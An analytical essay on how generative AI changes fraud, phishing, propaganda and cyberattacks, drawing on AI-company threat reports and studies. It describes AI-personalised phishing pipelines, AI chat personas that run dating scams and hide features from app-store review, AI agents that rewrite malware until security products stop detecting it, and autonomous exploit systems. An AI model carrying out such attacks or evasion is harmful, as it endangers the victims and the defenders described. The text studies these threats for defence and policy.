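Receipts make up 99.9% of these cases and 0.6% of the money. About 248,000 average receipts would equal the loss from the one call. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the call is famous for the size of the loss and AppZen sees only its own customers' claims. The receipt total also consists of claims that AppZen caught, while the company in Hong Kong sent the money. But even if AppZen had caught only one fake in 100, the total for all the fakes would have been less than $15 million.

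With so large a payoff, a fraudster can fail often and still make money. If preparing a call costs $10,000, one success in 2,500 attempts breaks even, ignoring punishment. An employee who claims $100 with a false lunch receipt and risks losing their job needs nearly every attempt to work. Such calls are still rare in the records, probably because they require more than a convincing face. The fraudsters also have to find somebody who can authorise large payments, learn enough about the company to give plausible instructions, and control bank accounts that can receive the money and pass it on before anyone objects. The employee already has an employer who pays expenses into their account.

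## Text: fraud messages, propaganda and mass-produced content

By early 2023 a free chatbot could write a fluent letter from a bank, two years before ChatGPT could draw a readable receipt. Text therefore provides the longest record for testing whether making misuse easier is enough to cause harm. If it is, frauds and campaigns that consist mainly of writing should have grown early and kept growing.

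How much a chatbot saves an offender depends on how often the scheme needs new text. Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender so that the recipient clicks a link or gives away a password. A generic one takes a few minutes to write and can go to any number of people. In spear phishing the attacker tailors each email to its recipient, so the work grows with the number of targets. In a romance scam it grows with every message:

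| Scheme | New text | Time to write it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A generic email to 4,010 people | 1 email | about 10 minutes |
| A personalised email to each of them | 4,010 emails | about 470 hours |
| Two weeks of chat on a network of dating apps | 2.36 million messages | about 39,000 hours |

The last two rows take their scale from real cases, a phishing trial and a fraud. They assume seven minutes to research and write a personalised email and one minute to write a chat message. Poor English probably kept few people out of generic phishing, since a scammer could copy a real bank email and change the link. The labour in the other two schemes was a serious burden.

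### Phishing trials

Researchers test phishing by sending people harmless imitations and counting who clicks. Three trials compared AI with human experts:

| Trial | People | Ordinary phishing | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Published 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| University staff | 7,741 | about 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), experts who followed a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts did much better than the language model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a tool that looked up each target, compiled a profile and wrote the email did as well as the experts. The result had already appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), so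 it reflects the models of that year. The sample was small. If the four groups were equal, each had about 25 people, and a measured rate of 54% could come from a true rate between about 35% and 75%.

The third trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, is large enough to separate the effect of fluent writing from that of personalisation. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues worked with a German university that was already running phishing training for its staff. Their software searched the web for each email address, and small open-weight models turned the first five results into a profile and then an email. A senior researcher wrote emails by hand to another 100 people, with the same kind of information and seven minutes for each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

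Fluent writing alone did not help the attacker. Of the people who received the generic AI-written email, 3.7% clicked, compared with 4.1% for the one written by a person. The comparison is imperfect because the AI email was a survey invitation and the human one was a password reset, and the topic may have mattered more than the writing.

Personalisation increased clicks, though probably by less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none, and the two groups may differ in other ways. About 300 people with public information received each generic email, and roughly 7% of them clicked on the AI version and 5% on the human one. Compared with these people, recipients of personalised emails were about one and a half to two times as likely to click.

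People with the longest profiles clicked on the emails only 6.3% of the time, about half as often as those with short or medium profiles. The models tended to paraphrase a long profile and lose the details that would have made the email convincing. This is a capability gap within text, where the gap had supposedly closed. A more capable model might not have it. The researchers deliberately used models that an attacker could run in private, and a small trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles.

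The human expert got 24 clicks in almost 12 hours of work. The software got 330, at about three cents per email. But an attacker often needs to compromise only one account, so the number of clicks matters less than the chance of getting at least one. If people decide independently and 4% click on a generic email, the chance of at least one click is 34% in an office of ten and 98% in a company of 100. In the office of ten, AI personalisation raises the chance to 65%, and an expert who spends 70 minutes on the emails raises it to 94%.

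It was therefore already easy to get a click from someone at a large organisation, and a small one was vulnerable to anyone willing to spend an hour on it. Faster personalisation makes the most difference to someone who wants to attack thousands of small firms and can't spend an hour on each. Personalised attacks were evidently worthwhile. Czybik and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. If the labour involved kept that share so low, it should now be rising. The trials can't show whether it is, because they measure how people respond to an attack, not how many attacks criminals attempt.

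They also don't measure what happens after the click. A criminal still has to obtain a password, get past any second check such as a code sent to a phone, and find something worth stealing. Researchers can't easily test those steps on real people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) didn't even measure success against real targets, citing ethical concerns, and asked volunteers to rate emails instead. The university trial also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates, and set the spam filter to let the emails through, which raised them.

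The filter may not have made much difference, since the university's commercial defences flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested against them. Defenders can use language models too, and in the 2024 trial Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms. If a bank or employer checked messages this way, getting them delivered could again become the hardest step for attackers.

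### Scams that depend on conversation

Many frauds need weeks of contact before the victim pays. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides them into three stages: a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that extracts the money. AI can write the messages for all three, so it is more useful to ask what scammers still have to supply themselves.

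One group, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. It bought social media advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered those who responded and sent them to Telegram, where human workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The workers then pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions" by bank transfer or digital wallet. The scammers' own notes suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Its investigators think such a scam needs a way to reach targets, in this case the advertisements, however much of the rest uses AI.

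Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more automated scheme. A company based in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Writing that many messages by hand in the same period would take about 350 people, each sending one a minute for eight hours every day. Users had to keep buying coins in the app to continue talking.

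The company nevertheless hired real people, about one for every three AI personas. It paid them for each live video call they took and each user they followed on social media. The personas had instructions to deflect any request for a call, and the software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The company had automated nearly everything else, so the fact that it was still paying for proof that somebody was real is good evidence that trust had become the bottleneck. Software for replacing faces in live calls exists, so the company may have found people cheaper or more convincing.

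Collecting the money also took work that had little to do with writing. The company hid some features while Apple and Google reviewed its apps, and varied the apps' code so that the stores would not link them. It could also route payments to outside processors. If the stores had rejected the apps, better conversation would not have earned the company any money. It is harder to tell how much the payment step limits scammers in general, because neither AI company counted the victims who agreed to pay but could not, such as when a bank stopped the transfer.

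This case is the section's strongest evidence for the ease view. In 2023 a chatbot could draft a romantic message for a scammer to send. By 2026 it could keep thousands of conversations going by itself. Hardly anyone would have hired 350 writers to flirt with users for a few coins, so cheap conversation may have made a low-paying fraud worthwhile for the first time, as a lower cost per attempt did in the rental example. But Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost. Dating sites with paid human impostors also existed before AI, so part of this may be AI replacing people in an existing fraud.

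Translation may have removed another bottleneck. A second group in Cambodia posed as American lawyers who could recover money lost to other scammers. It used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from its targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer, but also to produce advertisements and fake bar association cards. Machine translation is much older than ChatGPT, and scam centres could also hire people who spoke the language. The change seems to be that the same workers can now sound like a lawyer or a girlfriend to targets in different countries.

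### Propaganda and the search for readers

A propagandist can now have a chatbot write any number of posts, articles and scripts, but still has to get people to read them. One batch of tweets comes close to testing these two steps separately. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, received over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, on an account with 827 followers, received 57.

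The tweets had the same writer, subject and timing, and their wording differed only slightly, so most of this enormous difference must have come from the accounts that posted them. Gaining 600,000 followers takes years, money or luck, and a chatbot can't generate them.

Both AI companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Higher categories mean wider spread. Five campaigns show how little the rating depends on the amount of AI text:

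| Campaign | Main use of AI | Means of reaching people | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on X | 1 |
| French advertising agency | 8,913 articles | About 70 new websites | 2 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented stories | Videos on several platforms | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff management | An established FM radio station | 4 |
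| Russian operation in Latin America | Mostly reports to a superior | A research centre with local staff | 5 |

The first four come from Anthropic's report, which covers nine influence campaigns. Three were in Category Two and three in Category Three, and Anthropic did not rate a group of accounts that wrote for Russian state media. Most of the material had little or no genuine engagement, and the material that state media distributed had the widest reach. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also gave a Category One rating to a campaign from China that criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

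The last row shows the reverse, a campaign with wide reach and comparatively little AI writing. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it is the first Category Five campaign that OpenAI has disrupted, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. But much of what the research centre published was original work by employees in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

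OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian front, a supposed institute in Israel with a website full of copied academic work. It also had a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia, and it used AI-generated posts to promote it all. It seems to have reached relatively small audiences. The front with real researchers had a much wider reach, but two cases can't prove much, and these also differed in country, subject and probably budget.

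These ratings are biased in favour of the distribution argument, because an AI company sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it and often bans them before they have time to find an audience. The scale also measures how far material spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. An operation in Argentina reached the low end of Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

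Videos can get far more views than an account has followers. A Russian-linked outlet called Newstop Africa had only 172 followers on X in August 2025, and none of its posts there had more than four retweets. But OpenAI counted about 255,000 YouTube views for 50 of the outlet's videos with an AI newsreader, on a channel with roughly 1,900 followers. On TikTok, one video reached 63,300 views and another had 87. Video platforms recommend material to people who have never heard of the account, so someone who can produce many cheap videos has many chances for one to spread. OpenAI found no sign that the videos had any effect beyond those views.

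### Editors, contacts and voters

The best reply to the argument so far is that AI can also help with distribution. Newspapers already have readers, and an editor is more likely to accept an article in fluent English from somebody who sounds like an expert. The Iranian operation that Bot Mutiny describes placed almost 100 articles under false names. Another campaign published in African news outlets as "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found 53 articles online under that name but no credible evidence that he existed. This kind of propaganda was partly limited by the ability to write, because propagandists needed a convincing article to reach an outlet's readers.

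Impersonation can also provide an audience. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an impersonator. The contacts already trusted the activist, so the group didn't need to win followers of its own. Persuading people one at a time used to take a skilled writer for each conversation.

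In a case from Anthropic's section on surveillance, someone working in Chinese who knew no Arabic used Claude over several days to try to recruit informants in Syria against Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies. This removed a language barrier, though an interpreter could have done the same. China was interested in Uyghurs abroad long before Claude existed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said more generally that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

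In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published in December 2024, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied deepfakes from elections, where many people had expected cheap fakes to do the most damage. They found that about half of the examples were not meant to deceive anyone. A forger could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, using ordinary editing software or an actor. They also argued that additional misinformation competes for the same limited attention, so producing more of it does not necessarily deceive more people. This argument resembles the demand view, except that the demand comes from the audience.

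Video generators have improved greatly since then, and Atherton's collection of reports on fake election videos from Kosovo shows that people use them. The text campaigns from more recent elections fit the older finding fairly well. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles and spread invented claims about the country's president. The editor had established channels, yet one post Anthropic could match to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views. In Malaysia, a Turkish company used Claude to build a system for targeting voters in all 222 constituencies, along with a network of about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had reached genuine communities. None of these cases shows whether anybody voted differently.

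### When volume is the product

Ease should matter most where an offender gets paid for quantity. LKM Company, the French agency in the table, is an example. It registered about 70 web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025 and filled the sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were made up, and others were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. The articles appeared under the names of invented journalists, and more than 250 fake X accounts commented on them.

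Rewriting almost 9,000 articles at ten a day would take one person about four years of working days. The agency needed a script that asked for every article in the same format, with an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the site. These features were meant to improve the sites' search rankings. Writing had clearly been the main cost of such a network, and AI removed it. Yet most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people.

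The network may still have succeeded commercially. Anthropic believes that the agency sold its services, because the politics changed from country to country in a way that suggested different customers. Customers can't easily measure influence, but they can count articles. The Malaysian system had a setting for the number of artificial views each politician should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Sellers like this can make money from volume even without an audience, as long as customers don't check the results closely.

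Some of the demand for volume comes from inside the campaigns. Instructions for the operation in Argentina required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement used it to polish reports on a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The most viewed image from that campaign that OpenAI could find on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. An organisation with hundreds of employees already had enough writers before AI, but its managers may still reward staff for producing more, even if nobody reads it.

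Small operators gained more. One person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and rotated through 29 accounts to avoid bans. The stories supported a party that had lost power in 2024, and the operator turned them into videos for supporters who could barely read. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which corresponds to about 100 runs of the program. One person could not easily have kept up that pace by hand, so Claude greatly increased what the operator could produce. However, Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos.

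As with fraud, the ranking depends on the measure. The French agency would be among the largest propagandists in Anthropic's report by number of articles, but its genuine audience would place it well below the radio station in the Central African Republic, where Anthropic removed a single account.

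## Cyberattacks: which stages attackers hand to AI

Breaking into a company's network involves more separate tasks than a fraud or a propaganda campaign, and writing messages is a small part of the work. The attacker has to study the target, prepare tools, get in, find something worth taking and get it out. Security specialists had names for these tasks long before generative AI, so researchers can use records of misuse to see which ones attackers hand to a model. If misuse depends on bottlenecks, attackers should want the most help with the tasks that used to be hardest.

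### The attack chain and the ATT&CK catalogue

Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, divides the *attack chain* into seven stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker studies the target's staff and systems. In weaponisation they prepare a harmful program or file, and in delivery they get it to the target, often by email. In exploitation they use a flaw to make the program run, and in installation they secure lasting access. In command and control they direct the compromised machine from outside. The attacker doesn't steal, alter or destroy anything until the last stage, actions on objectives.

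MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, is more detailed. It groups specific methods, called techniques, under 14 goals, called tactics. In burglary, getting into the building would be a tactic and climbing through an unlocked window a technique. One tactic, *lateral movement*, means going from the first compromised computer to others on the same network. Some tactics have no fixed place in the chain. For example, attackers try to avoid detection at almost every stage.

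### What made attacks expensive before AI

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that measures bottlenecks by cost, identifies seven typical cyberattacks. The researchers drew on records of past break-ins and on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The seven are phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of attacking websites, and "zero-day" attacks, which use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The researchers chose attacks that were common, damaging and seemed likely to be helped by AI, so their selection can't show how much AI matters to cyberattacks in general.

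Rodriguez and colleagues argue mainly that AI could lower the cost of attacks. An expert may need months to find a zero-day flaw, and this expense has limited such attacks to well-funded groups. If AI did the same work in an afternoon, many more people could afford to try. The researchers therefore propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track consumer prices.

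To find the expensive stages, they asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and the direct expenses for each stage. The researchers valued the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total:

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
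|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 of 13 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 of 13 | 18% |

If AI made weaponisation free, an attack with these average costs would become 36% cheaper, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 attacks instead of one. Free installation would save only 3%. Even if AI did all the reconnaissance and weaponisation, 45% of the cost would remain, so costs would fall much further only if AI also took over work in the later stages.

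These shares come from a small group of colleagues who looked at some of the most damaging attacks since 2010, and a single case can change them considerably. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the last stage's share falls from 18% to 11%. An ordinary criminal who reuses someone else's program would also spend far less on weaponisation than these attackers did.

The team also gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking exercises that tested the skills needed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. The published success rates correspond to 6 of 15 exercises in avoiding detection, 3 of 10 in malware development, 1 of 9 in gathering information and 1 of 16 in exploiting flaws. The model often made small mistakes in long sequences of commands, or kept trying slight variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly made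 attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them new abilities.

That result dates from early 2025. The skill at which Gemini did worst is now one of the strongest, at least in the best models. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in 2026, finds and exploits flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Models on general sale have also improved a great deal. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to search network device software around the clock. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month.

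### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

The study by Guru and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of how attackers divide the work. They summarised what each of the 832 banned accounts had done with Claude in the year to March 2026, and matched the methods to the ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, covering all 14 tactics. Half of the accounts used Claude for 16 techniques or more. Some uses were far more common than others:

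| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the target's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an attack than after entering a network. Moving laterally, gaining higher access rights, stealing data and causing final damage together made up only 8.7% of the observations.

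The contrast between early and late stages is less clear than this suggests. Attackers can collect data from a computer only after breaking into it, yet more than half of the accounts used Claude for data collection. This is probably because the catalogue classifies a technique by its purpose, not by when the model was involved. A program for copying a victim's files would then count as data collection even if Claude wrote it weeks before there was a victim. The larger difference seems to be between building tools and operating them inside somebody else's network.

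The mix changed only slightly over the year. Between the first and second halves, account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Capability development, which is mostly malware, fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues don't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Under either reading, if the figures refer to shares of accounts, at least 57% of accounts in the second half still used Claude to develop capabilities.

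### How the risk score works, and what its rise shows

The risk ratings changed much more. Accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% of the total in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

The rating comes from a score between 0 and 100 that adds up three parts: how threatening the person behind the account appears, how much Claude contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage they did or could have done. Guru and colleagues add the parts because multiplying them, like the steps of the rental fraud, would give a score of zero to an attacker who had working malware but no known victim, and Anthropic would overlook somebody it ought to watch. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves rather than how likely the attack is to work.

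This makes the rise harder to interpret, because any of the three parts could have caused it. Claude improved a great deal during the year. If it gave more useful answers in the second half, an attacker with the same aims and requests would have scored higher. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic may have started to catch dangerous users it would have missed earlier, or to see more of what each user did.

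They still think part of the change is real, because more people, including people with little skill, asked for help with work inside a network. The rise in account discovery fits this, since the technique usually implies that the attacker is already inside. But a rise of 8.9% in one technique is small compared with a rise of 22.6 percentage points in the share of riskier accounts, so attackers' behaviour probably changed less than their ratings did.

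The score was only weakly related to the attacker's skill. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and what remained, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. This roughly fits the ease view, under which a capable tool should let unskilled people do what only experts could do before. But an attacker's skill is hard to judge when the model carries out most of the attack, and errors in judging it would also weaken the correlation.

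The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But their scoring gives it one of the highest risk weights, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why attackers mostly used AI to build tools

One possible explanation is that models were better at building tools than at using them. The Google DeepMind exercises partly support this, because Gemini did best at avoiding detection and developing malware, which were also the most common uses in Anthropic's accounts. But the comparison involves different companies' models and only a few exercises per skill. The timing also counts against this explanation. Models became much better at long tasks between March 2025 and March 2026, so if weakness at these tasks had been the main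 obstacle, work inside networks should have grown quickly. Instead, Guru and colleagues describe the pattern as stable.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is stronger evidence against this explanation. A group that Anthropic suspects of working for a state used Claude Code, a version of the model that can run commands as well as write them, to carry out most of the attack chain. Claude studied the targets, exploited flaws, moved through networks and extracted data, and it chose its own next steps and which data to take. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. So a commercially available model could already carry out the later stages midway through the study period.

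This group received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many techniques as its 30. It differed in having built software around Claude that connected the model to existing security-testing tools and let the model move from one stage to the next without waiting for instructions. Few other attackers had such software at the time. The lack of it, rather than the model, may therefore have been the bottleneck for work inside a network.

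Attackers may have needed help only with preparation. This partly fits the expert survey, in which weaponisation was the most expensive stage and installation the cheapest. Fewer attackers also reach the later stages. If 100 people build malware and only ten of them get into a network, at most ten could use help with lateral movement. The 54 accounts could therefore be a large share of the attackers who got that far.

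But some methods that are common in real break-ins, such as those for attacking cloud services, were relatively rare in the accounts. Attackers evidently reach this stage, yet most of those in the study did not use Claude for it, perhaps because their older tools worked well enough. That would be a good reason not to use AI in 2025, but a weaker one in 2026, when some criminals used AI agents to complete this work in a few hours.

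Safeguards could also have produced the pattern, if Claude helped with preparation but refused to take part in a live attack. Refusals affect what attackers can do. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by the company's Threat Intelligence Group, describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week. Gemini refused the group's requests for material that broke Google's rules.

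Refusals probably do not explain the mix of tasks, however. A request to write a harmful program is among the easiest to recognise, whereas a request to list the users on a network looks like routine work for an administrator, so we would expect refusals to result in less malware and more work inside networks. Bans are a more plausible influence. As with propaganda campaigns, Anthropic may have closed many accounts while their owners were still preparing, before they asked Claude for help with the later stages.

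Finally, the sample may favour code. Claude Code accounted for 80% of the users in the study, and people who choose a coding tool presumably want code. Selecting accounts with enough detail to classify may have added to this bias, because such accounts are more likely to contain long programming sessions than a few chat questions. Guru and colleagues found that users of the chatbot, the coding tool and the direct programming interface had similar risk scores. This suggests that the mix of products did not skew the scores, but it does not show that users of each product asked for the same kinds of help.

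In the tracker's May 2026 edition, Google reports that attackers most often use AI as other people do, for research and for solving technical problems, whereas malware development is the most common technique in Anthropic's data. Some of this difference must come from differences between the companies' products, so the 67% figure probably overstates how many attackers in general use AI to write malware. The rarity of lateral movement is harder to attribute to the sample, because an attacker inside a network would want a tool that can run commands.

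Ease of use seems to explain more of the pattern than the model's ability does. Anyone with an account could get code by asking for it, but most attackers would have had to build software to have a model operate inside a live network. If this explanation is right, attackers should have used AI more in the later stages once they could download such software.

### From assistant to operator, 2025 to 2026

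In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran. Three months later, Google found government-backed groups using AI at every stage of an attack, but had not yet seen them achieve anything that fundamentally changed the threat. Anthropic had already disclosed the espionage campaign by then, but the two companies see different users, and Google was judging the overall effect of AI rather than whether one group had managed to automate its work.

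In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day attack program that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Its analysts recognised the style of an AI model in the code, which contained textbook explanations and an invented severity rating. The program could bypass the second login check of a widely used administration tool, and several criminal groups planned to use it against many targets at once. Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

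The program only worked for someone who already had a valid username and password. AI had removed one obstacle, but the groups still needed stolen passwords. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, have since made these easier to collect. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from the September edition in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud computing resource, then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours.

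*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a further step that Google announced on 16 November. Investigators found a server with a system called exploit_agent, which monitored widely used software for security updates. Whenever a company fixed a flaw, the system identified the flaw, wrote a program to exploit it and attacked computers that did not yet have the update. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google believes this was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end.

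A person had still set up the system, since one of its files contained instructions for where the user should enter the access keys for AI services. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reports that Google places the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is involved. The two descriptions are compatible if a person starts the system and chooses its general aims, and the AI does everything in between.

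It is less clear how well the system worked. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded. Some AI-written attack programs failed, and the tools often left traces that defenders could recognise. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. AI has evidently made attacks much easier to attempt, but attempts can increase greatly without a similar increase in successful attacks.

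Otto also gives Google's count of zero-day flaws that attackers had used. It averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August. We would expect this rise if AI had removed the step that took the most resources in the zero-day attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed. But the count does not show which flaws attackers found with AI, and August may have been an unusual month. Defenders also have better tools, and may now notice attacks that they would have missed in 2025. Google sells security services, so it benefits when customers worry about automated attacks.

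The cyber chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, shows more of what happens after a break-in. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of only giving advice. One affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

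A Russian espionage group went further and automated its efforts to evade detection. Its AI agents checked whether security products had started to recognise its malware, then rewrote and tested the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to gain time by learning to detect a tool, because attackers had to pay for a new one, but this group can now replace its malware at very little cost.

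The software that once set the November 2025 campaign apart has also spread. Several groups in the report used attack frameworks that anyone can download, and Anthropic found the same way of working among state services, criminals and a lone activist. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published at the end of October, warns of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use automated security-testing software. Work inside networks spread to new kinds of attackers after the surrounding software became available, which is good evidence that this software had been a bottleneck. But models improved during the same months, so the spread can't be attributed to the software alone.

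None of this shows how common such attacks are. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. If it banned 1,000 attackers in a year and described the ten most advanced, those ten would look much the same whether the other 990 were running automated break-ins or asking for help with a faulty script. The 832 accounts are closer to ordinary misuse, but the data on them end in March 2026. Some attackers, including ones without a state's resources, now use AI in the later stages of an attack, but nobody will know whether most do until the larger study is repeated.

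In Anthropic's cases, attackers still chose most of the targets themselves, reviewed what the AI had found and decided how to make money from it. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

### Valuable targets and weak ones

An attacker can start with a victim and look for a way in, or start with a weakness and attack whoever has it. A demand view fits the first approach and an ease view the second. The cases from 2026 include both:

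| Operation | What decided the target | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Value: Ukrainian officials, diplomats and makers of military drones | More than 20 organisations |
| French-speaking activist | Value: European political parties, media and think tanks | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Weakness: organisations that had left login details exposed | 1.8 million apps searched |
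| exploit_agent | Mostly weakness: computers without the latest updates | Not disclosed |

The spies and the activist were after particular people and organizations, and AI let them pursue more victims with fewer people. The activist worked alone and got into a third of the 42 targets. When a target was hard to reach directly, the spies looked for an easier route through a weaker one. They compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used the hotels' networks to reach the phones and computers of people connected with Ukraine.

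The ShinyHunters affiliates worked in the reverse order. One used software to download 1.8 million Android apps and search each one for login details the developers had left inside. Nobody would do this by hand, since most apps contain nothing useful. Once the attackers had a working login, they looked for anything valuable, usually customer data they could use for extortion. Exploit_agent also searched for weaknesses first, although Matthews reports that its operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

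Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers still mostly exploit known flaws that nobody has fixed, but do so faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic found that the attackers in its cases relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting outdated equipment, though some groups also discovered new flaws. This favours the ease view of how attackers choose their methods, because most still have enough easy flaws to exploit even though AI can now find difficult ones.

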